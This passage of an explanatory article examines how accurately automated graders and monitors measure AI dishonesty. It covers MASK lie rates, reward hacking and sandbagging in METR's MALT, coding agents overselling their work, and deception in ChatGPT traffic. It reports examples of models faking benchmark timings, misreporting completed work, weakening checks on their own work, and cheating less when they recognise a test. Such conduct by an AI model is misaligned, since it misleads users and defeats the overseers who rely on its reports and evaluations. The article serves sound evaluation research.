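| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Ravikumar) | Films | 100% | 98% | 4.5% | 22% |
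| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Ravikumar) | Local businesses | 100% | 88% | 13% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Ravikumar) | Toys | 80% | 76% | 25% | 36% |
| Typical grader (AICET) | Code feedback | 25% | 96% | 4.4% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (AICET) | Code feedback | 54% | 84% | 17% | 24% |

Only the first four rows of the table concern fabrication directly. If the true rate were 2%, the reported rate would be more than double that in every row and above 10% in four of the six.

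Developers' own graders can't all be this inaccurate. A grader that wrongly flagged 12% of clean outputs could not have produced the 4.2% rate that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. Either OpenAI's grader has a higher specificity than most of those in the table, or the outputs it graded were easier to grade. None of these experiments shows how many fabrications OpenAI's grader misses.

A study's results also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis used at least three different graders for AA-Omniscience between November 2025 and August 2026. Newer graders are more capable, so the figures for GPT-4 Turbo probably understate how well current graders perform. But newer models may also write more convincing fabrications, and they can combine information from distant parts of a document, which caused Bespoke-MiniCheck to raise false flags when it read documents in sections. It isn't known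 which effect is larger, and labels for older models aren't enough to find out.

Human disagreement limits what these comparisons can show on difficult subjects. If two experts agree on only 85% of a set of claims, a grader that agrees with one of them 85% of the time performs as well as the other expert, but the same figure would be poor on claims where experts agree 99% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting outputs by how much the human raters agree and, within each group, comparing the grader with one rater held back from the panel. The paper concerns software engineering, but its method would suit fabrication graders for claims in law or medicine, where a single annotator's labels may hide real uncertainty.

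A grader's accuracy depends at least as much on the subject as on the choice of model. The same grader with the same instructions misjudged 2% of films and 22% of toys, probably because films have well-known titles while toys come in many sizes and versions with similar names. A tester who had validated it only on films would have missed its higher error rate on toys. Legal citations, medical advice and an agent's account of its own work differ from one another far more than two product catalogues do, so a grader needs a separate check on each.

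## Experiments that check dishonesty graders

A fabrication grader compares an output with the evidence, but a dishonesty grader must also establish what the model believed or did, which the output alone doesn't show. It is therefore more likely to wrongly flag an honest mistake than any other honest output, and honest mistakes are usually much more common than lies.

### How MASK measures lying

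The MASK test of Ren and colleagues has 1,500 examples. The researchers keep 500 of them private to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. Each example centres on a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

The tester asks the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For a yes-or-no proposition, the tester uses two indirect questions to check that the model's belief is consistent in related contexts. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the capital. The tester also gives the model a prompt that gives it a reason to make a false statement, such as a request for a press statement in which the truth would be awkward.

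The grader identifies each reply's position on the proposition, counting "some people say" as no position and "all scientific evidence indicates" as a firm one. Code then compares the two positions and records a lie if they differ. Code makes this comparison because a grader that compared the replies directly proved unreliable.

MASK records a reply as evasive if the model takes no position under pressure, and records no belief if the model's neutral answers conflict. Neither counts as a lie, but both stay in the denominator of the lie rate, so having consistent beliefs on more examples makes a model look worse. Suppose two models each lie in half of the cases where they have a consistent belief. If one has a consistent belief on 60% of the examples and the other on 90%, their lie rates are 30% and 45%.

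Ren and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent beliefs, and that models trained with more computing power tended to have lower honesty scores. The more consistent beliefs may explain part of the lower scores. The researchers also calculated a lie rate that excludes examples where the model has no consistent belief, which avoids this confound.

### Where MASK can misjudge a reply

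| Step | Possible false positive | Possible miss |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting the belief | A consistent guess passes for a belief | One stray answer hides a real belief |
| Getting a statement under pressure | The model treats the request as role-play | The model misleads by leaving something out |
| Reading the replies | The grader takes a hedged reply for a firm claim | The grader takes a firm false claim for evasion |

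A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no proposition will give the same answer to all five neutral questions about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). If it then gives the opposite answer under pressure, MASK records a lie, although the model had no belief to contradict. Real guesses are probably not independent, and a model that tends to say yes would give five matching answers more often.

The same check also makes MASK miss some lies. A model that expresses its real belief nine times out of ten will do so on all five questions only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so MASK would miss about two-fifths of its lies.

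One of MASK's six types of example has no neutral questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that these examples give the model the facts privately and encourage it to tell the user something else. The tester can treat those facts as the model's belief, so unstable beliefs are not a problem. But a model that overlooked or misread the facts would still count as lying.

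A grader that read hedged replies a little more strictly or loosely could change the lie rate noticeably, because borderline cases are common. Among the models for which Ren and colleagues show a breakdown, none was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6%, so at least 27% of its cases were evasions, refusals or cases without a consistent belief.

To validate the grader, the researchers labelled each grading step by hand for 150 examples from all the models and types of prompt. The hand-labelled results agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 91%. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader was too strict or too lenient. If 13.6% of the verdicts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet were wrong, its true lie rate could be anywhere from 13% (if every error was a false positive) to 40% (if every error was a miss). For a newer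 model with a measured rate of 5%, the same disagreement would allow a true rate anywhere from 0% to about 19%.

The hand labels test how well the grader interprets replies, but they can't show whether the neutral answers reflect a belief. A person reading five consistent guesses can't recognise them as guesses any better than the grader can.

Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its own replies, in a follow-up prompt meant to take it out of its role and remove the pressure to lie. Excluding evasive replies, its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. Where they disagreed, the label may have been wrong, or the model may still have been playing its role. This check isn't fully independent either, because the model draws on the same knowledge to answer the neutral questions and the follow-up.

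### Whether role-play counts as lying

Many MASK prompts give the model a role and a reason to say something false. A critic can object that a model playing the role is following an instruction, like an actor, rather than lying. The user who asks for a false press statement presumably knows it is false. On this view, many of MASK's flags are false positives even when the grader reads every reply correctly.

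Ren and colleagues designed their test to exclude obvious role-play, fiction and silly requests, such as a prompt to say that the moon is made of cheese. They also avoided placeholder names like "John Doe", which might suggest to a model that nobody will read the text. The remaining prompts call for statements that could plausibly deceive a real audience. No type of prompt accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies when the researchers averaged across models.

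This answers the objection as it applies to readers of a press statement, who could be deceived whether or not the user is. It is weaker evidence of the model's intent, because the test assumes intent from the scenario. When the researchers added an instruction to be honest, the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models rose by 12.2% and 8.8%, so some of the measured dishonesty depends on how a model weighs competing instructions.

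Whether these flags are false positives depends on what the rate is for. In some MASK examples the model lies directly to its user, and in others it writes something that could mislead other people. A single combined rate doesn't suit either purpose well, because someone deciding whether to trust a model's answers needs the rate for lies to the user, while someone worried about propaganda also needs the rate for the other examples.

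### Honest failures and manipulated scores

For agents, a tester can use a record of the agent's actions instead of an elicited belief. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether graders could use such a record to tell manipulation from honest failure. An agent had to match a list of orders to delivery records. It could see its score, the share of orders on the list that it had marked complete. It could inflate this score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking an order complete without a supporting delivery record.

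Marking unfinished work complete is dishonest in the sense used here, because it contradicts the agent's own record. Removing orders is less clearly dishonest, since the final report can be literally true. An honest report can also be false. In one illustration, an agent worked on all six orders, made mistakes on three and marked all six complete. Another agent did three orders correctly, skipped the other three and marked all six complete. Both agents had a visible score of 100% but completed only half the work correctly.

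Kezendirane labelled each run by replaying the agent's actions in a simulator. Software checked whether the agent had used either trick, then reversed its effect to see whether the trick had raised the score. The labels don't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript, but they can't show whether the agent used a trick deliberately or out of confusion.

The graders received up to three levels of evidence. The lowest level contained only the task and the agent's final report. The next added the full log of actions and results, and the highest also added software notes on each change, such as whether a completed order had any supporting evidence. The main tests used the highest level.

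The agent, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, produced 58 runs that counted towards the main test: 14 with attempted manipulation, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. The narrow grading instructions defined manipulation as only the two tricks, while the broad instructions included any action that raised the score without real progress.

| Grader | Manipulation caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged | Measured rate (true rate 24%) |
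|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow instructions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad instructions | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, narrow instructions | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad instructions | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 17% |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 26% |

When the instructions changed, the Llama grader went from flagging most runs to missing most manipulation. One of its verdicts on an honest success was unreadable. Gemini, which was also much better at the task, distinguished manipulation from honest failure more reliably. With broad instructions, it caught 64% of the manipulation (interval 39% to 84%) and flagged 3% of the honest failures (1% to 15%). The two fixed rules did best, but Kezendirane wrote them specifically to detect these two tricks.

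Giving graders the software notes as extra evidence did not always help. Gemini with broad instructions caught 9 of the 14 cases with the notes and 11 without them, though removing the notes also raised the number of honest failures it flagged from 1 to 3. The Llama grader with narrow instructions flagged 20 honest failures with the notes and 10 without them.

Zero flags in nine honest successes is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 30%, so nine successes are too few for a useful comparison with failures. Kezendirane therefore ran a larger study with an even smaller agent, which produced 162 honest failures and 113 honest successes. With narrow instructions, the Llama 8B grader flagged 48% of the failures and 35% of the successes. With broad instructions, it flagged 30% of the failures and 26% of the successes.

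In 160 of the 162 failures, the visible score was lower than the agent's real progress because the agent had done work without marking it complete, so an inflated score can't explain why the grader flagged these runs. It seems to have flagged ordinary work at a high rate, and a little more often when something had gone wrong. Only 4 further runs contained one of the two tricks, for a true rate of 1.4%, but the grader with narrow instructions would have reported about 42%.

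If a grader flags honest failures more often than honest successes, the dishonesty rate it measures depends partly on the model's competence. Suppose a grader flagged 3% of honest failures and no successes. A model that never cheated but failed 80% of its tasks would have a measured dishonesty rate of 2.4%. An equally honest model that failed only 20% of its tasks would have a rate of 0.6%, a quarter as high.

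Kezendirane also scripted a trick that none of the instructions mentioned, in which the agent added orders from outside the task and completed them to raise the share of orders completed. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, although most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders. The Llama grader, given the log and narrow instructions, flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest runs with the same number of unfinished orders. But all of its explanations gave the same wrong reason, that the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer who checked those explanations against the log might well have dismissed the 25 correct flags.

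In the same test, Gemini with the log and broad instructions flagged 7 of the 25 honest runs. The same setup had flagged 3 of 35 honest failures in the first study. A false-positive rate measured on one set of failures may therefore not apply to another, even within one artificial task.

Agents' false claims of success are closer to plain dishonesty. Kezendirane cites a 2026 study by Advani that used AUROC to measure how well graders detect these claims. AUROC is the chance that a grader gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and no grader exceeded 0.65 on one benchmark or 0.54 on another. The graders relied on signs such as confident closing language instead of checking what the agent had changed.

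### Auditors and balanced test sets

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a set of 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. It covers reward hacking, in which an agent tries to bypass or ignore a task's constraints, and sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately underperforms. Both can involve dishonesty, though neither is quite the same as it, because an agent may present a hacked result as genuine or pretend to be trying when it is sandbagging. METR's best graders caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging with thresholds set to wrongly flag 5% of clean runs.

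In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with two of the original graders and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same false-positive rate, the best graders caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. A news report on the study, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, says GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches.

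A grader with 98% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would produce the reported ratio if about 3.3% of runs contained misbehaviour. Out of about 62,000 runs, roughly 2,040 would contain misbehaviour, and the grader would catch 2,000 of them. It would also wrongly flag 3,000 of the 60,000 clean runs.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the graders they tested are unsuitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second conclusion is too generous if the estimate is the raw share of flagged runs, which must be corrected before it is a good estimate. In this example, the grader would flag 5,000 of 62,000 runs, or 8.1%, about two and a half times the true rate.

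Test sets often hide this problem because they contain far more misbehaviour than real use does. MALT has 1,505 sandbagging runs produced by prompting and 1,014 clean runs that people reviewed. Here is how a grader with METR's figures for sandbagging, 78% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, would perform on different mixes:

| Share of runs with sandbagging | Measured rate | Share of flags that are right |
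|---|---|---|
| 60% (1,505 sandbagging and 1,014 clean) | 49% | 96% |
| 10% | 12% | 63% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.5% |

A grader could have 96% precision on the test set and still be wrong in six out of seven flags if sandbagging occurred in only 1% of runs. METR warns that the frequencies in MALT are not meaningful estimates of how common the behaviours are. Precision is even lower when a grader is worse at separating good runs from bad. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), only about 1.6% of flags would be right if 1% of transcripts contained sabotage.

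The choice of examples can also make a grader's sensitivity and specificity look better than they are. METR found examples of reward hacking partly by searching for keywords and unusual scores, which probably favours obvious cases. For the sandbagging runs, it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another Claude model remove mentions of those instructions from the reasoning. METR notes that these prompted examples are often obvious. Its main test also left out runs with other kinds of odd behaviour, so the graders never had to distinguish those from the behaviour they were meant to detect.

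Graders missed some blatant cases. In one run, an agent that had to make a program faster altered the clock so that the scoring software would measure only a thousandth of the actual time. The grader o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations".

MALT also includes 8,229 runs that METR presumes are clean but has not fully checked. METR expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong, so a perfect grader tested on these runs could appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%. METR avoids this problem by reporting its graders' results only on the reviewed runs.

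Long records are harder to grade. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that combines several test sets, found that the four strongest graders it tested were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, two sets with long records of tool use, than on its four other open-ended sets. Balanced accuracy also fell, so the mix of good and bad runs doesn't fully explain the gap. A grader validated on short conversations may therefore do much worse on the record of an agent's full day of work.

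Graders that investigate on their own can be too trusting or too suspicious. METR's investigators, quoted by Hall and Thompson, used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse more than a thousand transcripts from a security incident. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. A grader that accepts the agent's account will miss dishonesty. Rosu and Wang (2026) found the opposite problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. Auditors trained with simple rewards learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. A reward that compared pairs of investigations worked better, but training still had to include models without planted faults to keep false positives low.

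### Claude Fable 5.2 and errors in human review

Human reviewers can dismiss a grader's correct flags as well as its false alarms. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes testing Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark that tempts models to cheat. Fable cheated in about 10% of runs on average, mostly in two of the test environments. The next-lowest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%.

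After a quick reading of the flagged runs, the tester, peralice, thought that bugs in the graders had produced false positives, because Fable's descriptions of its work seemed honest. A closer reading showed that these descriptions were false. Fable had claimed to use numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference materially changed what its solutions did.

Mistakes like this can make an accurate grader look unreliable. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 runs are dishonest, and a grader flags all 90 along with 10 clean runs. A reviewer who rejects the 10 false flags but is persuaded to clear 60 of the dishonest runs will report a dishonesty rate of 3% instead of 9%. Based on the reviewer's labels, the grader's false-positive rate will appear to be about 7%, when it is really about 1%. Anyone who uses those labels to correct later results will subtract too much. This error is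 likely to be larger when the model's false explanations are more convincing.

In a separate experiment, peralice added one line to a test environment in which Fable 5.2 tended to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 therefore cheated about 60% as often as Fable 5.1 without the line and about 13% as often with it, so the apparent improvement depends heavily on whether the prompt mentions a test.

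A better grader would not solve this problem, because the model's behaviour itself changed. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, even a perfect grader will measure a lower rate than users would experience. But the result comes from a single environment, and peralice chose the added line because an earlier experiment had suggested it would be the most revealing. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it "very tentative".

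Anthropic has published evidence that a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, also responds to being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness. At that level, signals inside the model connected its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice or action. A grader assigned these scores too, so they can also include false positives and misses. cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect this awareness had on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much the audit's other results would differ if the model did not think it was being tested.

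## Rates measured in real use

A model has less reason to suspect a test when it is working for a real user. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts of its own work into tests and ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of test as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. In 62% to 76% of samples from tests for misaligned behaviour, the model's private reasoning dealt with how it would be graded or monitored, compared with 0.12% of ChatGPT conversations.

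Real users also bring tasks that no tester thought of. ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5.1 contained a new kind of deception called calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as though it had run a search.

Unlike a good test, records of real use have no stored right answers, so the grader must work out from the transcript alone what was true. Users also choose which model gets which task, so two models' rates can differ because their tasks differ.

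### Overselling by coding agents

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, is one of the few studies of real use that outsiders can check. It covers about 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work.

Transluce counts a session as overselling if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript shows. The agent need not intend to mislead, and the session still counts if the false impression is later corrected. Transluce also measured monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission.

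A case is "severe" if the behaviour is flagrant or has serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production. A claim that the agent had some reason to believe, such as one based on a misread log, doesn't count as severe. In one severe case, an agent had to ask a user to make a series of product decisions, but the tool for asking was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent invented a choice each time and saved the choices in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

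| | Sessions graded for overselling | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own sessions | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Transluce had Claude Fable expand a short description into a detailed rubric for the grader, Claude Opus 5, and staff then edited it. They ran the grader on 100 random sessions, read cases it flagged as severe, compared its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set, and rewrote the rubric. After several rounds, they had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe flag and decide whether to overturn it. Staff read the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

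This procedure was meant to prevent false positives among the severe cases, but Transluce gives no false-positive rate or sensitivity. The 1.8% corresponds to about 86 flagged sessions. Small error rates would change it a lot:

| Clean sessions wrongly flagged as severe | False flags among the 86 | True rate if the grader misses nothing | True rate if it misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.8% | 3.6% |
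| 0.5% | about 24 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 1% | about 47 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1.8% | 86 | 0% | 0% |

A check on 100 sessions is too small to distinguish these rows. It would include only about two severe flags. Even if all 100 sessions were clean, a grader with a 1% false-positive rate would have a 37% chance of flagging none of them, and one with a 0.5% rate would have a 61% chance. Transluce also used these sessions to rewrite the rubric, so they are not an independent test. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 clean sessions with no false flags.

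Transluce's own sessions are better evidence. The grader flagged severe overselling in only about four of the 3,627, so its false-positive rate there is unlikely to be above about 0.3%. If the same limit held for SWE-chat, at least 1.5% of SWE-chat sessions would still contain severe overselling.

However, SWE-chat contains many more borderline cases. Suppose the grader's only mistake is to mark 2% of mild overselling as severe. That would produce about four false flags in Transluce's sessions, enough to account for every flag there, and about 32 in SWE-chat. The SWE-chat rate would then be 1.1%, even though the grader misjudged mild cases equally often in both sets.

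The simplest way to settle this would be for people to read all 86 flagged sessions, which would give the precision on the traffic that Transluce measured. Outsiders could do this too, because Transluce has published the raw data.

Reading the flagged cases would not reveal the ones the grader missed, and there may be many. Under the rubric, the grader should treat a case as not severe when the evidence is unclear. Transluce found it hard to detect lies of omission, such as an agent calling its work ready to merge when it had never started the required reviews. The transcripts often don't include the full codebase, so the grader can't always tell how much a skipped test mattered.

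Transluce warns against using its results to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 oversold its work in 62% of 37 sessions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 17% of 46. That gap is too large to be sampling noise, but differences in the tasks could explain it. If every model oversold its work in 20% of small tasks and 60% of large ones, a model given 90% large tasks would oversell in 56% of its sessions, and a model given 90% small tasks would oversell in 24%.

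One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions contained explicit code-review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. The 1.9% rate of severe monitor evasion therefore depends heavily on one person's projects, and a confidence interval that treats the 4,990 sessions as independent is too narrow.

### Deception in ChatGPT traffic

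OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often a monitor flagged deception in a large set of conversations representative of ChatGPT use. The monitor read the model's private reasoning and looked for replies that misrepresented that reasoning or the model's actions. It flagged about 4.8% of replies from o3, the older model, and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 Thinking.

OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall, or sensitivity, at 84%. These two figures are enough to correct a measured rate, because there are two ways to count the correct flags. They are the number of flags multiplied by precision, and also the number of deceptive replies multiplied by recall. Setting these equal and dividing by the total number of replies gives

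true rate = measured rate × precision / recall

Multiplying the flagged rate by precision and dividing by recall corrects for a grader's errors. The grader in the earlier example flagged 135 of 1,000 outputs, 90 of them correctly, and 100 were actually fabricated. Its corrected rate is 13.5% × (90/135) / (90/100) = 10%, which is the true rate. The same correction gives 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 = 2.0% for GPT-5 Thinking and 4.6% for o3, so the monitor's false positives and missed cases seem to nearly cancel out.

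But the formula works only if all three figures come from the same traffic, and OpenAI took precision and recall from a separate internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. OpenAI doesn't say whether people labelled this dataset or what share of the conversations were deceptive, and precision depends on that share. If half were deceptive, the published figures would imply that the monitor wrongly flagged 20% of the honest ones. At that error rate, it would have flagged about 20% or more of ChatGPT replies, instead of the 2.1% it did flag.

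If the monitor made errors equally often on the dataset and on real traffic, at most about 10% of the dataset can have been deceptive. The true rates still depend heavily on the exact share:

| Deceptive share of the dataset | Implied false-positive rate | True rate, o3 | True rate, GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 9% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

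The published figures are therefore compatible with GPT-5 Thinking deceiving users in one reply in 50 or one in 500. They all indicate an improvement over o3, provided the monitor was equally accurate on both models.

Some flags were also debatable. One category covered responses in which GPT-5 Thinking left out citations that its instructions required. It did worse than o3 only in this category, and OpenAI notes that there were often no relevant sources to cite.

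For factual errors, OpenAI used a different grader with web access, again on prompts representative of ChatGPT use. People agreed with this grader on 75% of the claims they checked. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. If so, the human labels were too unreliable to confirm an error rate of a few percent. Examining only disagreements also can't reveal errors that both the grader and the people missed.

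### Newer rates by category

Williams and colleagues provide a more recent and more detailed measurement, based on about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and about 200,000 with GPT-5.2 from the preceding winter. GPT-5 Thinking graded the conversations, with separate instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. For the kinds shown here, the grader received the model's private reasoning as well as its final reply.

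| Flags per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 322 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 259 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 207 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16 | 8 |

The name "fabricated facts" is misleading because the category covers only dishonesty, meaning cases where the model presented information as true after indicating in its reasoning that it was not. An invented citation would not count if the model's reasoning gave no sign that it was false. The 0.32% rate for GPT-5.4 is therefore not ChatGPT's hallucination rate, which could be much higher.

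These rates aren't comparable with the 2.1% for GPT-5 Thinking either, because the grader and the categories changed. They also leave out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and they acknowledge that these graders may be imperfect. They don't report precision or recall, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply the formula. The lower of the two models' rates provides a partial check, because it limits how high the grader's false-positive rate can be. If the grader for lying about tools was equally accurate on both models, it wrongly flagged at most about 65 in 100,000 clean replies. At least 142 of GPT-5.4's 207 flags would then be correct, so the increase would be real. The same check is weak for fabricated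 facts, where it guarantees only about 54 correct flags out of 322.

A clerical mistake can distort a rate as much as a grader can. The researchers first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, and noticed the mistake only after looking at GPT-5.4's results.

### Replaying real conversations

The study mainly aimed to predict these rates before a model's release. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then graded the new replies, and their forecast was the share they flagged.

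The forecast for lying about tools was 198 per 100,000, close to the 207 later measured in real traffic. The forecast for fabricated facts was 127, but the measured rate was 322. For calculator hacking, the forecast was about a twentieth of the measured rate. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue, though they were better in most categories where the rate changed by half or more.

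Comparing the forecast with the measured rate tests how well the replay imitates real use. It doesn't test the grader's accuracy, because the same grader produced both numbers. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean replies, both rates would include about 150 false flags per 100,000 replies and would still agree.

Replay is more useful than raw traffic for comparing models, because both models can answer the same conversations. Comparisons based on raw traffic are hard even within one company. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

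The 34 flags for serious misbehaviour that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra came from a replay of this kind. The monitor raised 73 flags for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same internal coding tasks, so Astra's rate was 53% lower. If the monitor errs equally often on both models, the real reduction is at least that large, because false positives add about the same number of flags to each.

There is good reason to doubt that the monitor's error rates are the same for both models. It relies on the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 37% of Astra's, the two models could misbehave equally often and still produce 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra.

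Replay doesn't completely hide the test from the model either. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra's advantage rose slightly to 57%. Stated awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference, but the monitor can't detect awareness that the models leave out of their reasoning.

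### When the measured rate is zero

An automatic check can also report no problems while people find many. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent was in commercial use, but a program generated the test conversations. People read the transcripts and recorded problems that recurred across conversations. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, and the automatic check had caught two of them, or 22% (interval 6% to 55%). Across all batches, the researchers reported a figure of about 18%.

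In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects. Only some of the 30 recurring problems found across all batches involved fabrication, such as invented prices. Others included replies in the wrong language and failures to keep track of an order.

The zero came mainly from how the company had connected its software. A language model graded each conversation and could write a note about a suspected bug, but the pass/fail check depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules, not on the model's scores or notes. In a later set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote such notes about 125, but the check passed all 220. The grader also had no category for mistakes about carts or order confirmations, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes about them under "brand voice".

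The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true rate from a measured rate of zero. When p = 0, the formula becomes (Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1), which is zero or negative for any grader better than chance. Either there were no defects or the check missed all of them, and the measured rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding no defects can't limit the true rate without independent human data. That is right when the check's sensitivity, the share of defects it catches, is unknown, as it usually is. If human labels have established the sensitivity, a zero can limit the true rate. When a check flags none of 100 conversations, its long-run flag rate is probably below 3%. The true rate is then below about 3.3% if the check catches 90% of defects, but it could be as high as 15% if the check catches 20%, and 60% if it catches 5%. If the check catches 3% or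 less, every conversation could contain a defect.

Defects seem to have been common. Two people independently read 80 of the generated conversations. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). When they disagreed, it was usually because one of them had missed a real defect.

The study also estimates that if a similar check reported a 10% defect rate, the true rate would be 29% to 56%. The researchers call this only a rough illustration. They assumed the check's specificity, and they used the share of recurring patterns caught in place of the share of bad conversations caught. These shares can be very different, because a check could catch one conversation showing each pattern and miss hundreds of others. The generated conversations also overrepresented the kinds of problems that the check was worst at catching.

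### Flags that people go on to check

A grader with many false positives can still be useful if people check its flags before counting them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had too many test transcripts for people to read. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes using language models to help find transcripts in which a model had cheated.

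Three reviewer models read each transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat on that test and information about the intended solution. For each suspected case, a reviewer gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, so a person can find the evidence quickly. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5, so scores of 9, 4 and 2 count as a detection but 8, 4 and 2 do not. This cut-off is reasonable for deciding what to read first, but a raw count of detections depends on where CAISI set it.

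Suppose that 50 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and that the reviewers catch 90% of these and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. They would flag about 145 transcripts, of which 45 contain cheating. Using all 145 as the final count would give a cheating rate of 1.45%, nearly three times the true 0.5%. But if people read the 145 and reject only the false flags, the rate becomes 0.45%. They would have read less than 2% of the transcripts, and the only remaining error would be the five cases the reviewers missed.

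## Rates that developers publish at release

Most people who choose a model can't read its transcripts, so they rely on the rates in the developer's system card. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that "safer than its predecessor" means the model scored better on a set of tests. The claim is only as sound as those tests. For each rate, a reader needs to know what counted as a bad output, how many cases were tested, what graded them, how often the grader is wrong and what the uncertainty interval covers.

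Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 measures honesty in several ways. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and the results here are for Mythos 5.1.

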